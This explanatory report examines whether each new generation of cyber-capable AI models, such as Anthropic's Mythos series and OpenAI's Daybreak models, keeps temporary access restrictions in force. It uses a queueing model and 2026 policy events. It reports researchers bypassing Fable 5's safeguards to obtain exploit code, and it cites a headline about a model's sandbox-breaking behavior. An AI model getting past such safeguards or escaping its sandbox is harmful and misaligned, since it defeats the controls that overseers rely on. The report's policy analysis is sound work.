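# The treadmill problem: whether each new AI generation reopens the attacker's advantage and keeps temporary restrictions in force

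## What is the treadmill problem?

Developers, and sometimes governments, limit access to some of the most capable AI models so that defenders can prepare before attackers have the same abilities. The treadmill problem is the worry that the next model will arrive before defenders have finished preparing, so that one temporary limit follows another without a break. The name is not an established term. The worry could apply to any field in which AI makes attacks easier, though most of the evidence so far comes from cybersecurity.

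A case from 2026 shows the pattern. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had trained a model named Claude Mythos Preview that surpassed all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. On April 7, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would keep the model from the public and give it to about 50 organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could make repairs first. By May 22, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs, many of them volunteers, but knew of only 75 fixes. Some maintainers had asked for fewer reports, according to the first progress update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Eighteen days later, Anthropic launched a successor, Claude Mythos 5, and again kept it to a small group, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model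 for general use* (2026). A stronger version, Mythos 5.2, followed in November, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organizations had to apply to use that one too.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to crash a machine, read private data or take control. Mythos Preview found one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. An exploit is a method, usually a piece of code, for using a vulnerability in an attack. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Someone has to confirm the flaw, report it, and write and publish the patch, and then every user has to install it.

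A zero-day is a software flaw that the developers do not know about, while an N-day is a known flaw that many users have not yet patched. N-days matter here because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw is. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview only a known flaw's public identifier and the record of the code change that fixed it. The model then wrote working exploits with no human help. One of them, against the Linux kernel, took under a day and cost less than $2,000. This kind of work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks.

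Skills like these are dual use, meaning they serve both attack and defense. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang both begin by looking for flaws. According to Carlini and colleagues, the ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to break into systems came with general gains in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for that purpose, and the same gains made the model better at writing patches. A developer therefore cannot easily remove the dangerous skills and sell the rest, but it can choose its users. Gated access means releasing a model, or some of its functions, only to vetted users. Anthropic has done both. It kept Mythos 5 for a small group and released the same underlying model to everyone else as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that hand risky requests to a weaker model.

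The developer of an open-weight model cannot restrict who uses it. The developer publishes the model's trained parameters, or weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them. No one can recall the copies. Restricting access to one company's model is therefore most useful while no comparable model is available elsewhere, and much less useful once someone publishes an open-weight equivalent.

### The argument in premises

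Two more terms help to state the argument exactly. A capability generation is a new model, or a group of models released close together, that can do things its predecessors could not. An offense window is a period in which attackers can use a new AI ability and defenses against it are not yet in place. The argument then runs as follows:

1. New capability generations bring new abilities to attack.
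2. Defenses against a new ability take time to mature.
3. The next generation arrives sooner than that.
4. Each offense window, or the prospect of one, justifies a restriction on access.
5. So some restriction is always in force.

The conclusion is about the series of restrictions and doesn't specify how long any single one lasts. If defenses take nine months and a new AI generation comes every six, each restriction can end on schedule, but at least one will always be in force.

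Evidence from spring 2026 strongly supports the claim that new AI generations bring new abilities to attack. Carlini and colleagues asked two models to write exploits for a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos Preview, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out some of Firefox's other defenses, so these were not complete attacks on a real user's browser, but that can't explain such a large difference between the models. One jump doesn't establish a treadmill, which requires later models to keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed. The best place to check for this is software that several generations have scanned in turn, such as Firefox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026)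 reports two remarks by Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox's maker, Mozilla. He said that each round with a new Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs, and that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. The supply of flaws therefore seems to be shrinking, but a better model still finds many more of them.

Hardly anyone disputes that defenses take time, but how much is an open question. The best evidence is in the records of patching and installation. On the day of the April announcement, developers had yet to patch over 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Most of the reports were new or still waiting for a human check. The May count was 75 fixes out of 530, but by convention developers get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that period had barely begun. Anthropic also thought it was missing some fixes that maintainers had made without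 announcing them. Still, it described the overload as real and said a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, not counting the time users take to install the patch. Delays are far longer in other fields. In 2016, NIST, the US standards institute, began work on encryption that could withstand quantum computers, which it believed were probably more than a decade away.

Whether the next AI generation arrives too soon depends on how much time defenders need and how much time passes between generations. Anthropic wrote in April that defending the world's computer systems "might take years", while AI capabilities were likely to advance substantially within months. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends that every business that uses software harden its defenses, ideally in the next few months. Release dates also suggest a fast pace.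 Mythos 5 came out in June, two months after Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.2 followed five months later. These dates probably overstate how often attackers gain a new advantage, because not every new version brings one. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on these models' cyber abilities, most of it came from Mythos Preview, and the reviewers expected their conclusions to hold for Mythos 5 as well. If the two models are that similar, Mythos 5 may not have given attackers a new advantage.

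Whether a window of attacker advantage justifies a restriction is partly a value judgment, and this is the easiest step in the argument to dispute. A dangerous ability might do less harm than people fear. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI note that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests, and that its launch brought no catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence, since attackers may have been slow to change their methods, but it shifts some of the burden of proof onto those who want restrictions. A restriction must also work to be justified. If rival or open-weight models catch up quickly, it will mainly hold back honest users.

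The word "some" in the conclusion also covers restrictions of very different severity. In August 2026 Anthropic said its gate had given defenders "a window of time" and began to let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5, although they could not prompt the model directly (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). A restriction this narrow would still make the conclusion true, but it is much milder than allowing only 50 organizations to use a model.

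### Toner's adaptation buffers

Helen Toner made the case for temporary limits that buy time in 2025, before Mythos, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Toner was then director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, and had earlier sat on the board of OpenAI. She accepted an argument common among people who worry about AI safety, which is that models are getting better at coding and science, that those skills could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that enough people would try, and that society cannot at present reliably stop them. But she rejected the conclusion many draw from it, that the only remedy is to stop such models from spreading. Her main example of this view was a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed to track advanced chips, lock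 down the weights of dangerous models and build in safeguards against misuse.

Her objection rests on two cost trends. Training the best model in the world gets steadily more expensive, but matching a given level of performance gets rapidly cheaper once somebody has reached it. She wrote that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. In *Helen Toner*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, she gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. It had matched what some of the leading American models could do, within months and at a lower price, but had not built anything better.

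So she separated two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever models are the most capable at the time, which are comparatively easy to watch because few organizations can afford to build them. A fixed-capability target is a stated level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid, which is just as dangerous in an old, cheap model as in a new one. Limits on access can be divided the same way. A frontier restriction applies to whichever models currently lead, while a fixed-capability restriction applies to any model with the stated ability, however old or cheap.

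Toner argued that misuse by terrorists and criminals calls for fixed-capability restrictions, which weaken over time. She asked readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. At first, inspectors could watch a few large enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Enforcement would become more invasive and less effective every year. In her view, AI is developing this way. Nuclear technology did not, which is partly why nuclear controls have worked fairly well.

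Toner proposed using the existing delay between the first demonstration of an ability at the frontier and its wide availability, which she called an adaptation buffer. She offered this as an alternative to simply letting every model spread, a position she attributed to many supporters of open-source AI and one that would leave the danger unchanged. During the buffer, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. In cybersecurity, they could train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the newest AI abilities into defensive products, and plan for recovery from large attacks. In biology, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and expand disease monitoring. Much of this work involves no AI. Toner offered the examples as sketches, saying that she was an expert in neither field.

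Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying wide release. Toner favored limited delays of this sort, including keeping the newest models private while open equivalents lag by months or years. Forecasters can also make the buffer start earlier by recognizing a dangerous ability before it fully arrives. She thought this had already happened for models that help novices make known pathogens, and that work on defenses should begin at once.

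Toner acknowledged that she did not "particularly like our chances" if AI advanced very fast, with several new kinds of misuse arriving within a few years alongside economic and political upheaval. Even a single threat might leave too short a buffer, or demand changes that were too hard to make in time. A new technique might suddenly make models that were already widely available much better at hacking. In the interview, she contrasted a teenager in a basement, who can start using a new model almost immediately, with the thousands of infrastructure operators who are slowed by very old code and complicated rules about what gets updated when.

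She feared that attacks would get through before defenders were ready, but she did not predict that restrictions would become permanent. The treadmill argument starts from the same shortage of time but concerns the other possible response, in which a company or government sees the buffer running out and restricts the next model too. In terms of her distinction between targets, a fixed-capability restriction cannot last long, because the cost of the ability keeps falling, but a series of them can last if each new one covers a newer ability. The series then works like a frontier restriction, even if nobody ever decided to adopt one. Anthropic's program for vetted security teams already somewhat resembles such a series, because since October 2026 it has covered the company's current models and "new models moving forward."

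### Both sides expect a next time

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models of the same class as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that capabilities would keep improving in many fields that can help both attackers and defenders. The company said this would "not be the last time" such a challenge arose, but it also hoped to bring about "a permanent advantage for defenders."

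Those two expectations are compatible only if defenders can build something that outlasts a model generation. Carlini and colleagues suggest this might be code with fewer bugs. In the long run, they expect developers to use models to remove bugs before new code ships, which would leave attackers less to work with. They cite fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until it crashes. People worried at first that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but today they are a standard tool of defense. Toner took a similar view in her interview, describing a dangerous transition period and not "a permanent state of danger". Neither Toner nor Carlini and colleagues say when the transition would end. The end is harder to predict because Carlini and colleagues see no sign that the models' abilities are about to level off, and the treadmill argument predicts that the transition will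 restart with every generation.

Others doubt that a head start changes much. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Micah Steffenson uses "treadmill" to mean the long contest in which attackers innovate and defenders catch up, rather than a series of limits on access. Steffenson, who works on protecting critical infrastructure at Idaho National Laboratory, grants that Anthropic's program may give defenders more time but expects the contest to go on as before. He would redesign power grids and water systems so that no digital attack could cause the worst failures.

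The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, published the sharpest criticism of the gates themselves at the end of June, in *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). It conceded that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind, but argued that such a restriction "sets dangerous precedents", which less well-meaning companies could later use to control who has access to AI and what kinds of answers users receive. It also saw a risk that governments would use safety reviews and export controls to discipline companies that displeased them. It preferred to put the effort into making computer systems resilient.

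If the restrictions never end, a few companies and government agencies will keep deciding who may use the strongest tools and on what terms. Rival firms, independent researchers and other countries can wait out a delay of some months, but permanent restrictions would leave them dependent on the consent of those companies and agencies.

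## When would a series of temporary restrictions amount to a permanent one?

Whether a series of restrictions leaves any gaps depends mostly on how long defenders need and how often a new danger arrives. A small model, created for this report, makes the relationship exact. Its inputs are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

The model uses three lengths of time. Defense time, D, is how long defenders need to make an ability much less dangerous, counted from their first access to it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) points out that a fix protects only the users who install it. D therefore runs until enough users have installed the fix. The generation interval, T, is the time between successive AI generations that open new offense windows. The catch-up lag, L, is the time between defenders' first access to an ability and attackers' access to an equivalent.

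Suppose that D is six months and L is four. Attackers get the ability when defenders still have two months of work to do, so the offense window lasts two months. If L were eight months, there would be no window. In general, the window lasts D − L, or zero if L is larger than D. If the developer had released the model to everyone on the first day, L would have been zero and the window would have lasted the full six months, so the restriction shortened the window by four months.

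It could not have saved more. If the developer kept the restriction for all six months, the last two would mainly hold back people who follow the rules, since attackers could already use something equivalent. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reaches a similar result with random waiting times. In its model, early access gives defenders a head start only if they deploy their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. In one example, defenders need two years on average, attackers need three months, and the restriction lasts one year. The chance of a head start is then about 11%, and even a permanent restriction would barely raise it.

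The ceiling on that chance is L/(D + L), where D and L are averages. L is plausibly six months to a year, since *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate in that range for how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. If D is six months, the ceiling is between 50% and 67%.

### How much time would be free of restrictions?

If each restriction lasts the D months that defenders need and a new one starts every T months, the average number in force at once is D/T. For example, if D is six and T is three, the average is two.

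If generations arrive at even intervals of length T and each restriction lasts for a time D, the share of time without any restriction is 1 − D/T, as long as D is shorter than T. When D equals T, each restriction begins on the day the previous one ends, so there is no unrestricted time. A longer D only makes the restrictions overlap.

AI developers don't release models that regularly. The opposite assumption is that generations arrive at random, as a Poisson process, so a new one is equally likely in any week, however recently the last one came. Some generations then arrive close together and others after long gaps. A given day is free of restrictions only if no new generation has arrived in the previous D months. The chance of that is e^(−D/T), where e is about 2.718. With D at six months and T at three, it is 13.5%, or about seven weeks a year.

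Those weeks would not come every year. The random version of the model is the same as a queue with unlimited servers, where each restriction is a customer being served. *Laplace Transform Effectiveness in the MGinf Queue Busy Period Probabilistic Study* (2021) gives the average time such a queue stays occupied. For restrictions, this means an unbroken run lasts T(e^(D/T) − 1) on average. In the example, that is about 19 months, followed by an average gap of three months.

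The free share is much higher if most new models don't open a new window. Suppose a developer still releases a model every three months, but only one in four gives attackers a new advantage. T is then 12 months, and the free share rises to 50% with even spacing and 61% with random arrivals.

| D (months) | T (months) | Average restrictions in force | Free time, even spacing | Free time, random arrivals | Average unbroken run, random arrivals |
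|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 0% | 13.5% | 19 months |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0% | 37% | 5 months |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 0% | 37% | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 50% | 61% | 2 months |
| 6 | 12 | 0.5 | 50% | 61% | 8 months |

Halving D through faster defense has the same effect on the free share as doubling T through slower AI progress, because the share depends only on the ratio of D to T. But restrictions and the gaps between them are both shorter with faster defense, so a company waiting for access would probably prefer it.

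The gain from a longer T also depends on someone recognizing when a new model poses no new threat. If a developer automatically restricts access to every top model, restrictions will start every three months even though real offense windows open only once a year. The public would then be free of restrictions 13.5% of the time, instead of the 61% that the actual danger would allow.

Because of the catch-up lag, attackers can have a lasting advantage even when restrictions are not continuous. Suppose D is six months, T is three and L is two, with evenly spaced generations. A developer who lifts each restriction as soon as attackers catch up has no restriction in force for one month in every three. But each offense window then lasts four months and a new one opens every three, so attackers always have at least one open.

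### Why equally good models do not settle the question

The length of the series depends on whether D/T falls. Debates about AI and security often focus instead on whether defensive models are as capable as offensive ones, but the answers to the two questions can differ.

Even if both sides always have the same model, the free share can stay low. Each new generation might let defenders work twice as fast but also speed up AI research, so that the next one arrives twice as soon. D would then fall from six months to three and T from three months to one and a half, leaving D/T at two and the free share at 13.5%. If attackers instead had slightly better models, but software companies and power utilities learned to install fixes within days, D/T would fall and the gaps between restrictions would grow.

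Harm can rise even when attackers and defenders speed up by the same factor. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models unpatched flaws as a queue. Flaws join the queue when somebody discovers or creates them, and leave when a defender patches them or an attacker exploits them. In an illustrative run, AI made all of these events happen four times as fast. The average number of open flaws did not change, but successful exploits happened four times as often. When only the attackers' side sped up, the average number of open flaws nearly doubled.

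*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* says that once attackers have caught up, the relative capability of the two sides decides the race. Relative capability affects how much damage attackers do during an offense window, while D/T determines how often a new restriction starts before the last one has served its purpose.

Defensive research can also change both parts of the ratio. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing AI for defense may speed up offense too. A program that halved D would leave the ratio unchanged if it also halved T.

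### What moves the three times

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes some of the forces behind these numbers. Training an image classifier to a certain accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better chips and better algorithms both contributed to the drop. The paper identifies two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer can reach a higher level for the same money, so the biggest spenders keep discovering new abilities first.

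The access effect shortens L and the performance effect shortens T, so the same progress that makes one restriction obsolete creates the reason for the next. This is a stronger basis for the treadmill argument than a run of recent release dates, because it doesn't rely on any one company's schedule. The argument still depends on training continuing to get cheaper and on extra performance continuing to yield new ways to attack.

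Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious users a "critical period", which is close to L. They suggest that leading developers should use this period to build defenses, with their stronger models, against the weaker models that others will soon have. Toner had heard people make the stronger claim that a frontier model can defend against anything less advanced. She thought this would work to some extent in some cases. A better model doesn't protect a hospital until somebody has used it to repair the hospital's systems, so having one shortens D but doesn't eliminate it.

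Their account also describes how the series could end. Some AI applications reach a performance ceiling, after which better models add little. For example, programs that recognize handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. If hacking has a similar ceiling, T would eventually become very long and the restrictions would expire. But weaker developers would also catch up with the leaders, and defenders could no longer rely on having the better model.

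Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, offer a different reason to expect an end. They modeled an attacker and a defender who search the same software for unknown flaws, each finding a random selection. The attacker benefits only from flaws that the defender has missed. Take a program with ten flaws and give both sides equal effort:

- If each finds two, the attacker can expect to have 1.6 flaws that the defender missed.
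- If each finds five, the number rises to 2.5.
- If each finds eight, it falls back to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, it is zero.

Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. When both sides are equally capable, increases in capability help the attacker at first and the defender later. If successive AI generations moved both sides past the point where this shift occurs, each would leave attackers with less of an advantage, until a new generation no longer gave them enough of one to justify restrictions.

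Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. They say that in the long run defenders would clearly win if they could find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appeared. The model has only one round of investment, so it cannot show how long the bad part of the curve would last. They suspected that more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but had not explored this in depth. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once a defender has found it, which leaves out most of D. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the result matters in practice only if companies invest in defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore give a good reason to think the treadmill could stop, but no reason to think it will stop soon.

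*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) discusses what defenders do during D. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing whether the capability exists or who has it. For example, a company facing scam emails written with AI could make its employees' contact details harder to find, train employees to spot fakes, and leave false documents on its servers so that a successful thief learns less.

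Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society assesses the risks and possible responses, then carries out some of those responses and measures the results. D is roughly the time one cycle takes. They warn that AI could raise "challenges faster than society is equipped to implement solutions", which in the model means D is longer than T. They also note that society took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood. AI may speed up the technical parts of the cycle, but it is less clear that it will speed up the parts that depend on laws, budgets and agreement between institutions.

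### Three meanings of "permanent"

The free share measures only one kind of permanence, a rolling restriction, in which another restriction has already begun by the time each model's restriction ends. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) draws a parallel distinction for attacks on AI systems themselves. Under certain conditions, such as repairs that work and updates that don't undo them, defenders eventually stop each particular attack. But if new kinds of attack keep appearing, there may never be a time when defenders have stopped all of them.

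A rule can also make a rolling restriction permanent by design. The commentator Rosenquist suggests in *Mythos Frontier AI Model Restrictions are Lifted* that regulation may need something like an "N-1 designation", under which the latest models would be restricted. If each one stayed restricted until its successor arrived, every restriction would last exactly T, and one would always be in force even if defenders finished their work in a week.

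A lasting ban is different because it restricts the same ability permanently. This would make sense if defenders could never finish, making D infinite. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still could not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. They argue that governments may have to limit the spread of such abilities outright. A single lasting ban reduces the restriction-free share to zero, however rarely new generations arrive.

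Such a ban may be hard to keep effective, as Toner illustrated with the uranium comparison. Bernardi and colleagues had made a similar point the year before. A lasting ban could therefore remain in force long after it had stopped keeping the ability from attackers.

Finally, a reviewing body or legal power may remain after the danger that justified it has passed, and it can matter even when no model is restricted. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), access to frontier AI is becoming part of countries' cyber defense, and another state's export decision can cut it off. A government whose access depends on another state has to plan for losing it, even while it still has it.

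A standing power ends only when somebody repeals it or the law lets it lapse, so faster patching doesn't end it directly, though D/T probably has an indirect effect. In the example where T is three months and generations arrive at random, the gaps between runs of restriction also average three months, and few governments would dismantle a review office for so short a time. When T is 12 months, the gaps average a year, which at least gives critics time to question the office's purpose.

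### What the model leaves out

The model counts every restriction equally, whether it shuts out nearly everyone or blocks a few functions. It also counts every offense window equally, but a single window that let criminals shut down hospitals would matter more than ten that exposed minor flaws. A government might reasonably accept a long series of mild restrictions to avoid such a window.

Some defenses carry over between generations. A company that learns to install updates automatically has shortened D for every later flaw, and one that separates its critical machines from the internet has protected them against future attacks. If enough defensive work carries over, D will shrink as the series goes on, and the fixed values in the table will be too pessimistic.

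Overlapping generations have the opposite effect. Real defenders slow down when they face too many threats at once, as the maintainers who asked Anthropic for fewer reports made clear. A queue with unlimited servers does not include this slowdown. In the model by Yun and colleagues, defenders have limited capacity and must spread it more thinly as open flaws accumulate. When D is already longer than T, the next generation can therefore make D longer still.

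D also depends on effort, which a restriction can raise or lower. A deadline may persuade companies to pay for repairs, but a restriction that looks likely to be renewed gives them a reason to wait. Restrictions also determine which defenders can start. Commey shows that restricting a model can delay ordinary defenders more than well-funded attackers if the attackers find substitutes faster. L varies between attackers, because a state agency may steal a model or build its own long before a small criminal group can download one.

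The hardest input to set is the point at which D ends. Yun and colleagues found that patching times for open-source flaws are heavy-tailed, so very long delays are not rare. D therefore depends heavily on how many of the slowest fixes defenders must finish before an ability counts as "much less dangerous". Given the same models and defenders, an official who lifts restrictions when 90% of the serious flaws are fixed might have long gaps between restrictions, while one who insists on 99% might never have any.

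## What happened to the restrictions of 2026 when newer models arrived?

OpenAI set the precedent in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released larger versions in stages and published the whole model about nine months later. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government introduced about ten restrictions, and almost none had an end date.

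### Mythos Preview, April to June

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* described Mythos Preview as a "gated research preview". The roughly 50 organizations with access included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for participants. It did not say when the preview would end.

On June 2, Anthropic said it could not open the model to everyone until it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of the model's hacking skills, and that no developer it knew of had built any. That day it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the program, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably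 need the best cyber tools, far more than the 200 or so organizations in the program.

The April gate was meant to give defenders a head start. The June condition concerned the model's safeguards, so a developer could meet it without anyone installing another patch. One week later, Anthropic decided it had met the condition.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) write in *The Next Mythos Moments* that the White House reportedly stalled the rollout of Mythos to more companies, and that officials gave a shortage of computing power as one important reason. Because danger was not the only thing that kept the program small, the number of organizations with access is an imperfect guide to how risky anyone thought the model was.

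### Was the June 2 order voluntary?

Also on June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on government review of advanced models before release. He had declined to sign an earlier version on May 21, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead in AI. PBS reported that the final order's review period was shorter than some in the industry had expected. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but stressed how much official machinery it created, and the firm's headline referred to "mandatory implications".

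*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) supports the reading that participation is voluntary. It directs agencies to design a framework that developers may choose to use. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get it next. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count, using classified tests of cyber ability. A separate clause bars officials from using these provisions to justify compulsory licensing or permits.

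The 30-day review comes before a developer shares the model with its trusted partners, and the order does not limit how long those partners may have exclusive access. Even if a covered model arrived every three months, no review would be under way for about two of those months, so a long series of restrictions would have to come from the partner stage.

Much also depends on whether the NSA moves its threshold, which the order's wording allows but does not require. If the threshold stays the same, the order works like a fixed-capability rule, and cheaper models will cross it every year. If the NSA raises it as models improve, the order's coverage will move with the frontier. The order has no expiry date, so it stays in force until a president revokes or replaces it.

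The order also left the existing legal powers of government departments intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

### Fable 5 and the export controls

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Axios pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards good enough for a model of this class. Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch.

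Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange and pass risky requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a trick that gets slightly past them will usually reach only harmless material. This gave the public most of the new model, but it blocked some ordinary security work as well as dangerous work.

All partners with access to Mythos Preview could upgrade to the stronger Mythos 5 from launch day, according to Anthropic, as quoted by ITPro. On ExploitBench, a test of turning a browser flaw into a full exploit, Mythos 5 scored 78%, compared with 69% for Mythos Preview and 40% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 roughly measures what the public was missing, since Opus 4.8 handled the requests that Fable 5 would not. Anthropic planned to widen access to Mythos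 5 gradually, in coordination with the US government. It also planned a program in which selected researchers could use Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards, but with its cyber safeguards still on.

This arrangement lasted three days. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export controls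 on a particular frontier model.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The statement mentions no end date for the suspension and no condition the company could meet to have it lifted. It later emerged that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards, prompting the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the exploitation task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight completed it.

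Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and officials may have known things they did not publish. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions anonymous claims that a group linked to China might have reached Mythos through the bypass. But if Anthropic's tests were right, the government shut down the newest model over something older models could already do, so its action worked as a frontier restriction, whatever officials intended.

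The controls ended in stages. On June 26, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exporting the models no longer required a license, ending an 18-day standoff, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, according to The Next Web, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

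Fable 5 came back on July 1 with an extra classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

Anthropic's promises to the government remained in force after the controls ended. It had committed to giving the government early access to any future model that would "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards. This review does not itself keep anyone from using a model, but it applies to each new model that meets that standard and has no end date. The Commerce Department also kept the power it had used to impose the controls, and Greenberg Traurig advised companies to prepare for export controls on other models. So far, however, the ban has not set a pattern for later releases. When Fable 5.2 arrived in November, Anthropic made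 it available to all users.

In the same weeks, the administration barred OpenAI from publicly releasing its latest model over similar cyber risks, then lifted the restriction at the end of June, according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins. They don't name the model, but it was almost certainly GPT-5.6, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that a process with unknown standards and contested legal authority may reward good relations with the government as much as safety. They also think the administration could have gone further. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, had called for developers to prove models safe before release, as drug companies must with new medicines.

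### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI was already sorting its users by how much it trusted them. C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils “Daybreak* describes how OpenAI's program for security professionals, Daybreak, began with three versions of GPT-5.5. Ordinary users had the standard safeguards, verified defenders had looser ones, and a more permissive model called GPT-5.5-Cyber was for specialists who break into systems with the owner's permission.

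On August 10, OpenAI reorganized the program around GPT-5.6. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argued that defenders had "a narrowing window to prepare" and that trusted defenders should have the best tools before attackers used AI at scale. The reorganization created two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to find unknown flaws, write exploits and refuse less often.

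OpenAI measured how often each version would carry out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login:

- GPT-5.6 Sol with its normal safeguards completed 1.5% of them.
- The Blue version completed 2%.
- The older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%.
- GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%.

Blue restricts this kind of work almost as much as the public product does. It helps with more routine tasks, like reviewing code and investigating break-ins, that the filters might otherwise interrupt. The new generation removed most of the refusals that had frustrated specialists in Red.

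OpenAI controls access through identity checks, monitoring and legal declarations, and from September 1 it also required individual members to use hardware security keys. It named no date or condition for opening GPT-5.6-Cyber to everyone else. But it let companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build Daybreak's models into security products and services for their customers, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported.

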